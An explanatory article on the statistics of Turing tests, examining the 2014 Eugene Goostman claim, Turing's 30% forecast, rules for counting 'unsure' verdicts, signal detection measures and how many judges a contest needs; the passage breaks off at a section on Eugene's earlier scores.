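# How many judges and conversations a Turing test needs: sample size, pass thresholds and the 30% fooling rate

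## The 2014 contest and the origin of the 30% mark

The Turing test compares a machine's conversation with a person's. A judge exchanges typed messages with unseen partners, some human and some machine, and then says which is which. The machine does better the more often judges fail to identify it. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", and enthusiasts have staged public contests based on it since the early 1990s. Turing didn't specify how many judges a test needs or how many conversations each should hold, and scholars dispute whether he ever set a passing score, so anyone who runs a test has to decide all three.

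The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), published on 8 June, made the best-known claim of success. It reported that a chatbot (a program that holds typed conversations) named Eugene Goostman was the first computer to pass the test. Vladimir Veselov and his fellow developers had given the program the character of a 13-year-old boy, whom, Veselov said, nobody would expect to know everything. Under the university's rule, a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in a series of five-minute keyboard conversations. Eugene convinced 33% of 30 judges. Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading who organised the event with Huma Shah, expected some people to object that other programs had already passed. He answered that this event had more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier one, that an outsider had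 verified it, and that the judges could talk about whatever they liked.

The University of Reading's *Computer or human* (2014), a notice published on 2 June, before the contest, states the same 30% rule, so the organisers did not pick the mark to fit the score. It also gives the nearest miss until then, 29% at Bletchley Park in 2012.

### Six sessions at the Royal Society

The contest took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) reports that it involved 30 judges, 30 hidden humans and five chatbots over six sessions. Each session had five judges, five hidden humans and all five chatbots. In each of the session's five rounds, every judge chatted with two witnesses at once, one human and one chatbot, in message boxes side by side on a screen. The organisers changed both witnesses between rounds, so each judge met every chatbot and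 every hidden human in the session once. Each judge took part in only one session.

With five judges and five rounds, each session had 25 tests, for a total of 150 over the two days. Each test contained two conversations, which gave the university its figure of 300. But each judge talked to Eugene only once, so Eugene's fooling rate is based on 30 verdicts, each of which is one judge's decision at the end of one test.

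The five minutes covered both conversations together. A judge could write to either side at any time, and when the time ran out the system stopped without sending half-typed sentences. One judge managed only six short questions to each side, mostly about height, weight, sex and age. When the judge asked about weight, the program replied with a line about a grandfather who had warned against giving out information, then asked where the judge came from. The judge, whom Warwick and Shah describe as an expert on machines and robotics, marked the program as human.

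All the judges knew that each pair contained one human and one machine. The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves and to keep their identities private, and did not pay them. The judges had answered a call for participants. They included a Fellow of the Royal Society, a professor of AI, a lord and two actors, according to *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016).

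The organisers' accounts conflict on whether judges could see the transcripts while deciding. According to the 2015 paper, they could see both in full, but according to the 2016 paper, the screen cut off after five minutes and they had to go by instinct and first impression. This matters because a judge who can reread an evasive answer is more likely to notice it.

After each test, the judge marked each witness on a score sheet as human, machine or unsure. For each machine, Warwick and Shah counted the verdicts of "human" or "unsure", and the share of such verdicts is the machine's fooling rate. They report the five rates as percentages, which can be converted to counts because each machine took 30 tests.

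| Machine | Verdicts that missed the machine, out of 30 | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | 10 | 33% |
| Elbot | 8 | 27% |
| JFred | 6 | 20% |
| Ultra Hal | 4 | 13% |
| Cleverbot | 2 | 7% |

Across all five machines, the judges failed to identify them as machines 30 times in 150, or 20%. Only Eugene passed the mark, and it did so by one judge. The rule required more than 30%, and nine judges would have been exactly 30%, so the claim of a historic first depended on Eugene fooling a tenth.

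### Turing's sentence

The 30% mark comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Turing begins with a parlour game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room puts written questions to a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and must then say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. He writes that this question replaces the original one about whether machines can think.

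The percentage appears several pages later, after a long explanation of digital computers. Before answering his critics, Turing states his belief that within about fifty years, programmers will be able to make computers play well enough that an average interrogator, given five minutes for questions, will have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling which player is which. The 30% mark comes solely from this prediction, since interrogators who are right at most 70% of the time are wrong at least 30% of the time.

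Turing's forecast gives the chance that an "average interrogator" will identify the machine correctly. The phrase refers to a large population of possible judges of varying skill, and the forecast concerns how often people drawn from that population would be right. It doesn't specify how many judges to use. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing imagines running the experiment with "a number of interrogators" and compiling statistics on how often they identify the machine correctly, but he sets the idea aside because he is asking about imaginable computers, not the ones available in 1950. According to the entry on the Turing test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he also didn't specify how long the game should last or how many times to play it before judging the machine.

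### A forecast or a pass mark

Warwick and Shah treat Turing's forecast as a rule. After quoting it in the 2015 paper, they write that, "to put this more simply, for a machine to pass the Turing test", interrogators must make the wrong identification more than 30% of the time. In the 2016 paper they give 30% wrong identification as the criterion for the three-person game. Both times they present the criterion as a paraphrase of the forecast, so they give no argument for turning one into the other.

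One could defend the use of 30% as a pass mark. Turing's opening question, whether the interrogator errs as often with a machine in the game as with a man and a woman, sets no percentage or time limit. His later sentence gives a percentage, a length of questioning and a kind of judge, all of which an organiser needs to run a contest. Turing then predicts that by the end of the century people will speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction, and he may have seen machines' success in the game as grounds for that change.

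Most of the scholars who responded were unconvinced. Jack Copeland, a philosopher who has edited Turing's writings, replied within days in HuffPost UK with *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*. He wrote that Warwick and Shah had mistaken a prediction about the year 2000 for a criterion for passing, and had ignored the criterion Turing did give. Copeland had identified that criterion ten years earlier, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper. On his reading, interrogators must err as often with the machine as they do in the game between a man and a woman.

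Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, made the same argument in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He said that Turing never set a 30% boundary, and that the figure was what Turing believed machines would achieve by 2000. He added that if fooling 30% of judges is enough, Eugene was not the first to pass, because in 1972 a chatbot called PARRY led 48% of the psychiatrists who judged it to believe they were dealing with a person with schizophrenia.

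Others also distinguish Turing's prediction from the standard for passing, though the 2014 contest is not their main concern. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calls the 70% sentence a "famous prediction" and says a machine passes if judges making repeated forced choices do no better than chance, or right half the time. Restrepo Echavarría, whom Giunti (2025) quotes and otherwise criticises in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, makes the same distinction. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, are more tentative. They write that the 30% benchmark "seems arbitrary" and that it is unclear whether Turing meant it as a definition of success.

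Turing's text supports the critics' reading of the 30% figure as a prediction rather than a pass mark. The sentence begins with "I believe", appears in a passage about Turing's beliefs, and leads into a defence of conjecture as a way to stimulate research. Similarly, a doctor who predicts that in fifty years a drug will help three patients in ten is not saying that this rate would make it a good drug. An organiser can still adopt 30% as the rule of a contest if it is announced beforehand, as Reading did, but the organiser then needs to justify the rule without relying on Turing's authority.

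### The jury of 1952

Turing came back to the subject in a radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC broadcast it on 14 and 23 January 1952, and the script survives at King's College, Cambridge, as Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952), *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*

In the test Turing described on air, a jury replaces the single interrogator of the 1950 paper. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine passes only if it fools "a considerable portion" of them. Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the partner really is a man. In a passage that Shieber quotes, Turing explained that a jury that never faced a man could say "It must be a machine" every time without thinking about the matter.

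In 1952 Turing wanted the test repeated, with a mixture of real people and machines, but he named no percentage. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot points out that when Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", Turing replied that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand any chance. In 1950 he had given computers fifty years to reach the 70% level. If that level was his pass mark, he had doubled his estimate in two years without remarking on it. He may have changed his mind, or Newman's phrase may have suggested a harder test, but the simpler explanation is that the fifty-year forecast described a stage well short of passing.

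Warwick and Shah cite the broadcast. They take Turing's jury to be nominally the usual twelve and note that they had thirty judges instead. Their judges did not do what Turing asked of the jury, at least with Eugene, because each judged five pairs and only one of the five included that program.

### Two formats and two kinds of rate

Turing thus described two designs, and experimenters have used both. In a *two-party test* the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine, as the jury does in the broadcast. In a *three-party test* the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and compares them, as in the 1950 paper. Warwick and Shah consider the three-party test harder for machines. One plausible reason is that the judge can compare the machine's answers with a real person's on the same screen, while a two-party judge has only a general idea of how people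 write.

The format also affects what a score means. Turing's interrogator must end by saying either "X is A and Y is B" or the reverse, so calling the machine human means calling the human a machine. The Royal Society judges used the three-party setup but marked each witness separately. They could call both human, and some of the judges who failed to identify Eugene as a machine did so, although they knew that one of the two was a machine. For this reason, Giunti notes that the 2014 contest was not formally a three-player test.

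Whatever the format, a test produces an *observed rate*, the share of fooled judges among those who happened to take part. Turing's forecast concerns the *true rate*, the fooling rate that would appear with unlimited judges drawn from the same population under the same conditions. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and a chatbot would fool exactly 2,500 of them in five minutes, a true rate of 25%. If an organiser invites 30 of these adults at random, seven or eight will be fooled on average, but it would not be surprising if one group of 30 had ten fooled judges (33%) and another had five (17%). Under Reading's rule, the first result would be a pass and the second a clear failure, even though the chatbot and the town were the same.

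## What counts as fooling a judge

Eugene's 33% depends on how the organisers counted the judges' marks. They credited Eugene for "unsure" as well as "human", so a judge who couldn't decide counted the same as one who took the program for a person.

### The marks behind the 33%

Warwick and Shah printed the transcripts of Eugene's ten successes and reported how each judge marked both witnesses. They also mentioned three judges who recognised Eugene as a machine but misjudged or doubted the human beside it. That leaves 17 judges who identified both witnesses correctly. The last column below shows which witness received the more human mark, ranking "human" above "unsure" and "unsure" above "machine".

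| Judge | Mark for Eugene | Mark for the hidden human | More human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | human | machine | Eugene |
| 3 | human | human | tie |
| 8 | unsure | unsure | tie |
| 10 | human | human | tie |
| 12 | unsure | human | the human |
| 19 | unsure | human | the human |
| 20 | human | human | tie |
| 21 | unsure | machine | Eugene |
| 29 | human | human | tie |
| 30 | human | machine | Eugene |
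| 9 and 14 | machine | machine | tie |
| 11 | machine | unsure | the human |
| the other 17 | machine | human | the human |

Six judges called Eugene human and four were unsure. Of those six, only judges 2 and 30 mixed up the two witnesses, calling Eugene human and the human a machine, which is the only mistake a judge can make in Turing's own game. The other four called both witnesses human.

Some of these marks depended as much on the hidden human as on Eugene. Judge 21 asked the human how many left hands they had and got the reply "The same as right hands, and how about you?" The judge marked the human as a machine and gave them 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Warwick and Shah suspect that the joke was the reason, because they had seen judges associate humour with machines before. Eugene had opened by passing on its guinea pig's regards, and the judge marked it "unsure".

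### Four scores from the same thirty games

If only a verdict of "human" counts as fooling a judge, Eugene fooled 6 out of 30 judges, or 20%, and needed ten to pass. Counting only those verdicts is the plainest interpretation of the University of Reading's rule, which requires people to mistake the computer for a human. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) repeated the rule in nearly the same words.

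The organisers' rule adds the four unsure judges and gives 10 out of 30, or 33%.

A third rule comes from a dispute over what Turing meant by "the right identification". In *Making the right identification in the Turing test* (2000), Traiger rejects the usual view that the test is about whether a computer can fool a person into thinking it human, and defends a test that follows the imitation game at the start of Turing's paper. Warwick and Shah cite Traiger for the view that a judge makes the right identification only by naming both witnesses correctly. Under this rule, a judge who is wrong or unsure about either witness counts as fooled, which adds judges 9, 11 and 14 and brings the total to 13 out of 30, or 43%. Warwick and Shah calculated this figure but preferred the 33%, because they take the phrase to refer only to the machine. In *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, however,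 they write that the interrogator makes the right identification by "declaring which is the human and which is the machine", which is the reading that yields 43%.

The 43% rule gives Eugene a point for each of Judges 9 and 14, even though both called it a machine, because they also called a human a machine. A program could therefore do well under this rule if the humans it is compared with seem like machines.

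The fourth way is to estimate how often the judges would have picked Eugene as the human if they had had to choose between the two witnesses, as Turing's interrogator does. Nobody at the Royal Society recorded such choices, so we have to reconstruct them from the published marks, assuming that each judge would have picked the witness they marked as more human. Eugene then wins three games, the human wins twenty, and seven are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives Eugene 6.5 out of 30, or about 22%. Depending on how the judges would have resolved the ties, Eugene's share could be anywhere from 10% to 33%. The judges might also have asked different questions had they known they would have to choose.

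| Scoring rule | Eugene's points out of 30 | Score | Score from blind ticking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "human" counts | 6 | 20% | 33% |
| "Human" or "unsure" counts (organisers) | 10 | 33% | 67% |
| Any error or doubt about either witness counts | 13 | 43% | 89% |
| Forced choice (reconstruction) | 6.5 | 22% | 50% |

The last column shows what a machine would score if judges ticked one of the three boxes at random for each witness. Under the organisers' rule, two of the three boxes count in the machine's favour. Under the 43% rule, a judge ticking at random gets both witnesses right only one time in nine. The difficulty of reaching 30% therefore differs with each rule, and random ticking would exceed it under all four. Eugene's judges did better than random ticking under every rule.

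### The case for counting "unsure"

Before the Eugene test, Warwick and Shah had offered judges an unsure box at Reading in 2008 and at Bletchley Park in 2012, as they note in their paper on the human viewpoint. They give their fullest defence of counting an unsure verdict as a point for the machine in *Taking the fifth amendment in Turing's imitation game* (2016). Turing's forecast concerns the chance of the right identification, which an unsure judge has not made. They write that a wrong identification is "anything other than the right identification", so the machine gets the point. They call their approach strict because it ignores mistakes about the human that would have raised the score.

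It is stricter than the 43% rule and more lenient than the 20% one. The argument also relies on a feature of Turing's game that the score sheet removed. When the only possible answers are "X is the machine" and "Y is the machine", every answer that isn't right is wrong. With a third box, an answer that isn't right isn't necessarily wrong. A judge with no idea would have to guess in Turing's game and would be right half the time, but the organisers' rule counts the same judge as wrong every time.

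Judges 12 and 19 correctly marked the human as human and knew that the other witness had to be a machine. If they had been required to give consistent answers, they would have identified Eugene as the machine. Without their two points, Eugene would have had eight, or 27%, which is below the 30% threshold.

The same 2016 paper by Warwick and Shah contains the best evidence against the rule. In the 2008 contest, a program called Brother Jerome suffered a technical fault and sent mostly blank lines. Judges marked it unsure in four of its twelve tests, or 33%, the same score Eugene got in 2014. One of these judges, the most accurate in the event, noted on the sheet that the test had failed for technical reasons. Another complained of not getting enough replies, and Warwick and Shah comment that in that case "the judge was not fooled". They say it would be churlish to claim that Brother Jerome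 passed the Turing test, but that it did if the argument is applied rigorously.

The same thing happened at the Royal Society, where Cleverbot answered none of the judge's messages in one game. The judge tried "silence is golden" and "shhh", then marked it unsure. Under the organisers' rule, that gave Cleverbot one of its only two points in the contest.

The serious flaw that Warwick and Shah conclude silence exposes in the Turing test is mostly in the scoring. They argue that without such a flaw, one would have to agree that stones think. Cleverbot's judge had correctly recognised the human in the other window, so under a forced choice Cleverbot would not have been counted as fooling the judge. Silence could still help a machine in a two-party test that allows an "unsure" verdict, because the judge has no second witness to reason from.

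After the ten verdicts were combined into a single percentage, people forgot the difference between judges who were unsure and judges who were fooled. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) describes all ten transcripts as cases in which Eugene duped the judge. Even Giunti, who rejects the claim that Eugene reached Turing's 30%, writes that judges identified it as human ten times.

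Experimenters can still let judges answer "unsure", since a forced guess would hide their hesitation. But they should report the unsure verdicts separately, because the choice of counting rule can change the result a lot, even in a large study. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, had 786 people work in small text-chat groups, some of which contained undisclosed AI teammates. Afterwards the participants judged each teammate as "human", "AI" or "not sure". Of 685 verdicts on AI teammates, 358 were "human", 217 "AI" and 110 "not sure". The fooling rate is 52% if only "human" counts, 62% if the unsure verdicts are dropped, and 68% under the Royal Society rule.

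### Separating ability from leaning

Even after a test defines what counts as fooling a judge, its fooling rate depends both on how well judges can tell humans from machines and on how readily they call any witness human. A judge who calls every witness human gives the machine a perfect score without comparing the witnesses.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It treats the judge's impression of each conversation as a point on a scale from machinelike to humanlike. In this model, impressions of humans and of machines follow bell curves of the same width, but the average is lower for machines. The judge says "human" whenever the impression is above a cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the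 cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages.

Both can be calculated from two rates. Let h be the share of humans whom judges call human, and f the share of machines that judges call human, which is the fooling rate. Then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that judges call humans and machines human equally often. A negative c means that they lean towards "human", and a positive c that they lean towards "machine".

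Now take two pools of judges, each of which talks to 100 humans and 100 machines in two-party tests.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans called human (h) | 90% | 40% |
| Machines called human (f) | 30% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.80 | −0.25 + 0.52 = 0.27 |
| c | −0.38 | 0.39 |

The machine fools 30% of the judges in each pool. Pool A's judges can still tell machines from humans quite well, while pool B's hardly can. Pool B's fooling rate is low only because its judges take most witnesses for machines, including most of the humans.

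Conversely, judges with the same ability can produce different fooling rates. If their ability stays at d′ = 1 and only their leaning changes, the fooling rate is 16% with c at 0.5, 31% with c at 0, and 50% with c at −0.5. An organiser could thus get a machine past the 30% mark by making the judges more trusting, without changing the machine or the judges' skill.

Real judges do tend to favour one answer. In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) built a program that imitates novice students learning to code. They showed 71 people twelve recordings each, a mix of real and simulated students, and asked which were real. The participants recognised 62.2% of the real recordings but only 43.4% of the simulated ones, so the program's fooling rate was 56.6%. The analysis found that they had very little ability to tell the two apart (d′ = 0.15) and that they tended to answer "real" (c = −0.24),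 which helped push the fooling rate above half.

AI judges can be much more biased toward one verdict. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models judged recorded spoken dialogues. Several classed most dialogues as conversations between humans, while another leaned the opposite way. A fooling rate from any of these judges would mostly measure that judge's bias.

The formulas can also be applied to the 2014 contest. They need two possible answers, so "unsure" is counted as "human", following the organisers' own rule. By that count, 10 of the 30 judges marked Eugene as human, and 25 marked the human beside it as human. This gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.27. The estimate is crude because it comes from few games and each judge's two marks depend on each other. In the teammate experiment, Yan and colleagues found a d′ of 0.117, also counting "not sure" as "human". Judges had much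 more trouble telling the AI teammates of 2026 from humans than they had with Eugene, and comparing d′ values doesn't require a pass mark.

In a forced choice between two witnesses, a bias towards answering "human" cannot affect the result, because the judge must call exactly one of them human. The judge can still favour one position, such as the left window or the first answer. An organiser can cancel this bias by putting the machine in each position equally often.

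Even in a forced-choice test, d′ can be low for two reasons, according to *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026). The machine's text may really resemble human text, or it may differ in ways that the judges miss. Participants saw pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by an OpenAI model. When participants had to pick the human answer, their d′ was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against the later GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself, as a judge, reached a d′ of about 2. People mostly missed differences that were detectable, so d′ depends on the judges as well as the machine.

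### What to settle before the first conversation

The organiser has to decide which answers judges may give and how many points each one earns. These include "unsure" and, if the test allows them, "both human" and "both machines". The wording of the question also matters. d′ against GPT-5 rose from 0.27 to 0.77 when Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick the AI answer instead of the human one. If judges give more than one kind of mark, the organiser must specify which one decides the result. At the Royal Society, for example, Judge 16 marked Eugene as a machine and then gave it 100 out of 100 for humanlike conversation.

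Organisers also need a rule for failed conversations. Warwick and Shah oppose voiding silent games, arguing that scientists can't ignore results they dislike. That is a good reason not to void games after seeing the verdicts, but it doesn't apply to a rule written beforehand. They also point out that any time limit on replies would have to apply to the hidden humans, who might then behave more mechanically. An organiser may therefore prefer to void only games with a confirmed technical fault.

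The pass mark has to be exact. Warwick and Shah require more than 30% in their 2015 report on the contest but "30% or more" in the paper on silence. With 30 judges, a machine that fooled nine would pass under the second rule but not the first.

Finally, the organiser should commit to publishing every mark for both witnesses, so that others can apply a different rule. Warwick and Shah gave enough detail to do this for Eugene. Their accounts show that at least two of the eight points for Elbot, the runner-up, came from "unsure" marks, so at most six judges called Elbot human, the same number as for Eugene. The published percentages don't show which program would have won if only "human" had counted.

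## How much thirty verdicts can show

By the organisers' count, Eugene fooled 10 of 30 judges. Cambridge University Press later asked Huma Shah whether a machine had passed the Turing test. In *Humane Humanoids vs. Mercantile Homo Sapiens*, Shah (2017) answered no, at least not in the sense Turing would have envisaged, but allowed that the 2014 contest might have overcome a first challenge, "wrong identification by 30% of a panel of judges". Counting is enough to check whether that panel reached 30%, but Turing's forecast concerns the true rate. The simplest way to estimate that rate from the panel is to treat the 30 verdicts as independent draws from one large population of judges.

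### The true rates that fit 10 out of 30

Score each verdict 1 if the machine fools the judge and 0 if it doesn't. If the true rate is p, the average score is p. The average of the squared scores is also p, because 1 and 0 are their own squares. The variance of one verdict is the average square minus the square of the average, or p − p², which equals p(1 − p). Variances of independent verdicts add up, so the number of fooled judges among n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number by n turns it into a rate, and the typical error of that rate, its *standard error*, is

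SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

For p = 1/3 and n = 30, the standard error is 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points. Each judge's verdict counts for 3.3 points, so chance alone typically moves the score by two or three verdicts. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so an organiser needs four times as many judges to halve it.

The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, here from 16.5% to 50.2%. It is unreliable in small samples because it computes the standard error from the observed rate, which may be well off the true one. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing every possible true rate with that rate's own standard error. It keeps each p that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate p̂. Solving for the two end points gives

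[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 10 out of 30, the interval runs from 19.2% to 51.2%.

A third method, the "exact" interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the true fooling rate at which the chance of ten or more judges being fooled is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the chance of ten or fewer being fooled is 2.5%. For Eugene, the interval runs from 17.3% to 52.8%. The exact interval is usually wider than Wilson's, but here the two are nearly the same. Eugene's result is about equally consistent with a program that fools one person in five and one that fools half.

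The other four machines also received 30 verdicts each. The Wilson interval is 14% to 44% for Elbot, 10% to 37% for JFred, 5% to 29.7% for Ultra Hal and 2% to 21% for Cleverbot. The contest gave good evidence that Cleverbot's true rate was below 30%, and borderline evidence that Ultra Hal's was. It didn't settle whether the true rates for Eugene, Elbot and JFred were above or below 30%.

### Testing "more than 30%"

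To test the claim that Eugene's true rate was above 30%, assume that it was exactly 30% and work out how often a score as good as Eugene's would occur anyway. The chance of exactly k fooled judges out of 30 is

C(30, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7³⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from 30. Adding up these chances for k = 10 to 30 gives 0.41. This is the *p-value*. A machine sitting exactly on the pass mark would do as well as Eugene in about two contests out of five, so the result is no reason to think that Eugene was above it.

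Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. If Eugene had fooled 13 judges, the p-value would have been 8.4%, and with 14 it would have been 4.0%. Eugene therefore needed to fool 14 of the 30 judges, or 47%, for the result to be significant evidence that its true rate exceeded 30%.

The same calculations show how well the contest separates good machines from bad ones. The table's middle column gives the chance of passing under the University of Reading's rule, and the last column gives the chance of reaching 14.

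| True rate | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 41% | 4% |
| 33.3% | 57% | 9% |
| 40% | 82% | 29% |
| 50% | 98% | 71% |

A machine with a true rate of 25% passes under Reading's rule one time in five. If Eugene's true rate was a third, it would have had a 43% chance of failing a repeat contest with 30 new judges. With 30 verdicts, no cut-off makes both kinds of error rare. Requiring 14 fooled judges prevents most false passes, but a machine with a true rate of 40%, well above the mark, would still fail seven contests out of ten.

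Smaller contests are easier to pass by luck. With 12 verdicts, a machine must be judged human four times to exceed 30%, and a machine with a true fooling rate of 25% does so 35% of the time. With 300 verdicts, the same machine passes about 2% of the time. Several contests for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, had four judges each, a number Shah and Warwick (2010) call "inadequate" in *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests*. A machine with a true rate of 25% would fool at least two of four judges, scoring at least 50%, 26% of the time.

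### Giunti's analysis

Giunti's objection to the 2014 claim would apply however many judges there were. In a three-party test with a forced choice, a machine indistinguishable from a person wins half the time. Turing's 30% is six-tenths of that, which Giunti takes as a sufficient "degree of humanness". The Royal Society judges marked each witness separately, so the ceiling there was instead the rate at which they recognised the hidden humans as human. Giunti argues that nobody can tell whether 33% is more than six-tenths of this rate, because Warwick and Shah don't report it.

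In the published marks, judges took the humans for human in 25 of 30 verdicts, or 83%, if "unsure" counts as "human". Giunti's standard is six-tenths of that rate, or 50%, so Eugene needed to convince 15 judges and convinced 10. The six-tenths comes from Turing's forecast, though, so anyone who doubts that 30% was ever a pass mark has the same reason to doubt Giunti's standard.

Giunti does carry out a significance test on another, smaller experiment. The philosopher Restrepo Echavarría had ten interrogators each question a person and ChatGPT-4, and nine of them identified both correctly. If all ten had been guessing, the probability of exactly nine correct answers would have been 0.98%. Restrepo Echavarría concluded that the chance of being wrong in saying that the machine fails was less than 1%. Giunti replies that a p-value must also include every other outcome that is no more likely than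 the observed one. Adding the probabilities of ten, one and zero correct answers brings the total to 2.1%. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and at the 5% level it is consistent with any rate of correct identification from 56% to 99%.

Giunti's procedure, applied to Eugene's score and a true rate of 30%, adds the chances of 0 to 7 and of 10 to 30 fooled judges, giving a p-value of 0.69. This is higher than 0.41 because it also counts low scores, but the conclusion is the same.

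Restrepo Echavarría also treated a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true. To calculate that probability, you need to assume how likely each true rate was before the contest. Suppose someone initially thought every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, and so gave a 70% chance that Eugene's was above 30%. After seeing 10 fooled judges out of 30, that person should put the chance at 69%. The contest would have ruled out very high and very low rates, but it would have barely changed that person's answer to the organisers' question of whether the rate was above 30%.

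### How many verdicts a fixed mark requires

An organiser who wants to show that a machine's fooling rate exceeds a fixed mark p₀ needs to limit both the chance of declaring success when the true rate is only p₀ and the chance of missing a machine whose true rate is some higher value, p₁. Common limits are 5% for the first error and 20% for the second, which means a power of 80%.

These choices determine the sample size. To keep false successes to 5%, the organiser must set the cut-off 1.645 standard errors above p₀, since 5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. To catch 80% of machines at p₁, the cut-off must also lie 0.842 standard errors below p₁. Both conditions describe the same cut-off:

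p₀ + 1.645√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n] = p₁ − 0.842√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

Solving for n gives

n = {1.645√[p₀(1 − p₀)] + 0.842√[p₁(1 − p₁)]}² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 30%, the results are as follows.

| True rate to detect | Verdicts needed | Lowest significant score |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 1,192 | 32.2% |
| 35% | 534 | 33.3% |
| 40% | 136 | 36.5% |

The formula uses a bell curve approximation, so exact binomial sums would give slightly different numbers. The required number of verdicts depends most on the difference between p₁ and p₀, because the formula divides by its square. Showing that a machine is barely above the threshold therefore takes a very large test, and Eugene's observed rate was barely above it. At the Royal Society's pace of 30 verdicts in two days, collecting 1,192 verdicts would take about 80 days.

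The organiser must choose p₁ before the contest, as the lowest fooling rate above the pass mark that is worth detecting. Putting the observed score into the formula afterwards shows only how large a new test would have to be if that score were the true rate.

An organiser who wants to estimate the true rate, rather than test it against a pass mark, can choose the width of the confidence interval. For a rate near 30%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points takes about 323 verdicts, and plus or minus 3 points takes about 897. Showing that a machine is practically the same as a person requires a different calculation.

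### Five machines at once

Eugene was one of five entrants, and the announcement was about whichever did best. Suppose all five had a true rate of 25%. Each would have an 80.3% chance of scoring below ten out of 30. If their results were independent, the chance that all five failed would be 0.803⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one passed would be two in three. The best of the five would score 10.3 out of 30 on average, or 34%, which is about Eugene's score, even though every machine's true rate was below 30%.

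This example assumes a higher rate than the five machines achieved, which was 20% overall. If each had a true rate of 20%, there would still be a 27% chance that at least one scored ten or more out of thirty. The final ranking is also uncertain. A chi-squared test, which measures whether several rates differ by more than chance would explain, gives a p-value of 0.08 for the scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. This means the scores of five equally good machines would differ at least this much in about one contest in twelve.

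The same 30 judges met all five machines, so the results were not fully independent. A more trusting panel would raise every machine's score, so if one machine passed, the others would be more likely to pass too. That makes the chance of at least one pass somewhat lower than two in three.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of machines. To keep the chance of any false success among five machines below 5%, the organiser tests each at 1%. With 30 verdicts, a machine must then fool at least 16 judges, because fooling 15 gives a p-value of 1.7% and fooling 16 gives 0.6%. The correction works even when the results depend on one another, but it makes good machines harder to detect. *Holm's method* is slightly less strict. It tests the best result at 1% and, if that succeeds, the next at 1.25%, then 1.67% and so on, stopping at the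 first failure. An organiser can also avoid the correction by naming in advance the single machine that the contest is meant to test. Eugene's result is not significant even without a correction.

The number of attempts also grows from one contest to the next. Shah recounts that a program achieved a 50% deception rate at the first Loebner Prize in 1991, when judges could ask each witness about only one subject. In 2011 the developer of Cleverbot reported that it was considered 59.3% human after 1,334 votes at a festival in Guwahati, India. If those votes were independent verdicts on Cleverbot, the standard error would be 1.3 points. But Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011) reports that 30 volunteers held four-minute conversations and half of them talked to Cleverbot. The 59.3% figure is therefore based on about 15 conversations, however many people voted on them.

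One can dismiss either result because the rules were different. But when many groups run contests under different rules, some machine will eventually exceed 30%. Anyone who calls that machine the first to pass should say how many attempts came before it.

### 25%, 29% and 33%

One version of Eugene's record gives it fooling rates of 25% in 2008, 29% in 2012 and 33% in 2014. These figures suggest that the program improved steadily until it passed the 30% threshold, but checking this requires knowing how many verdicts each figure is based on.

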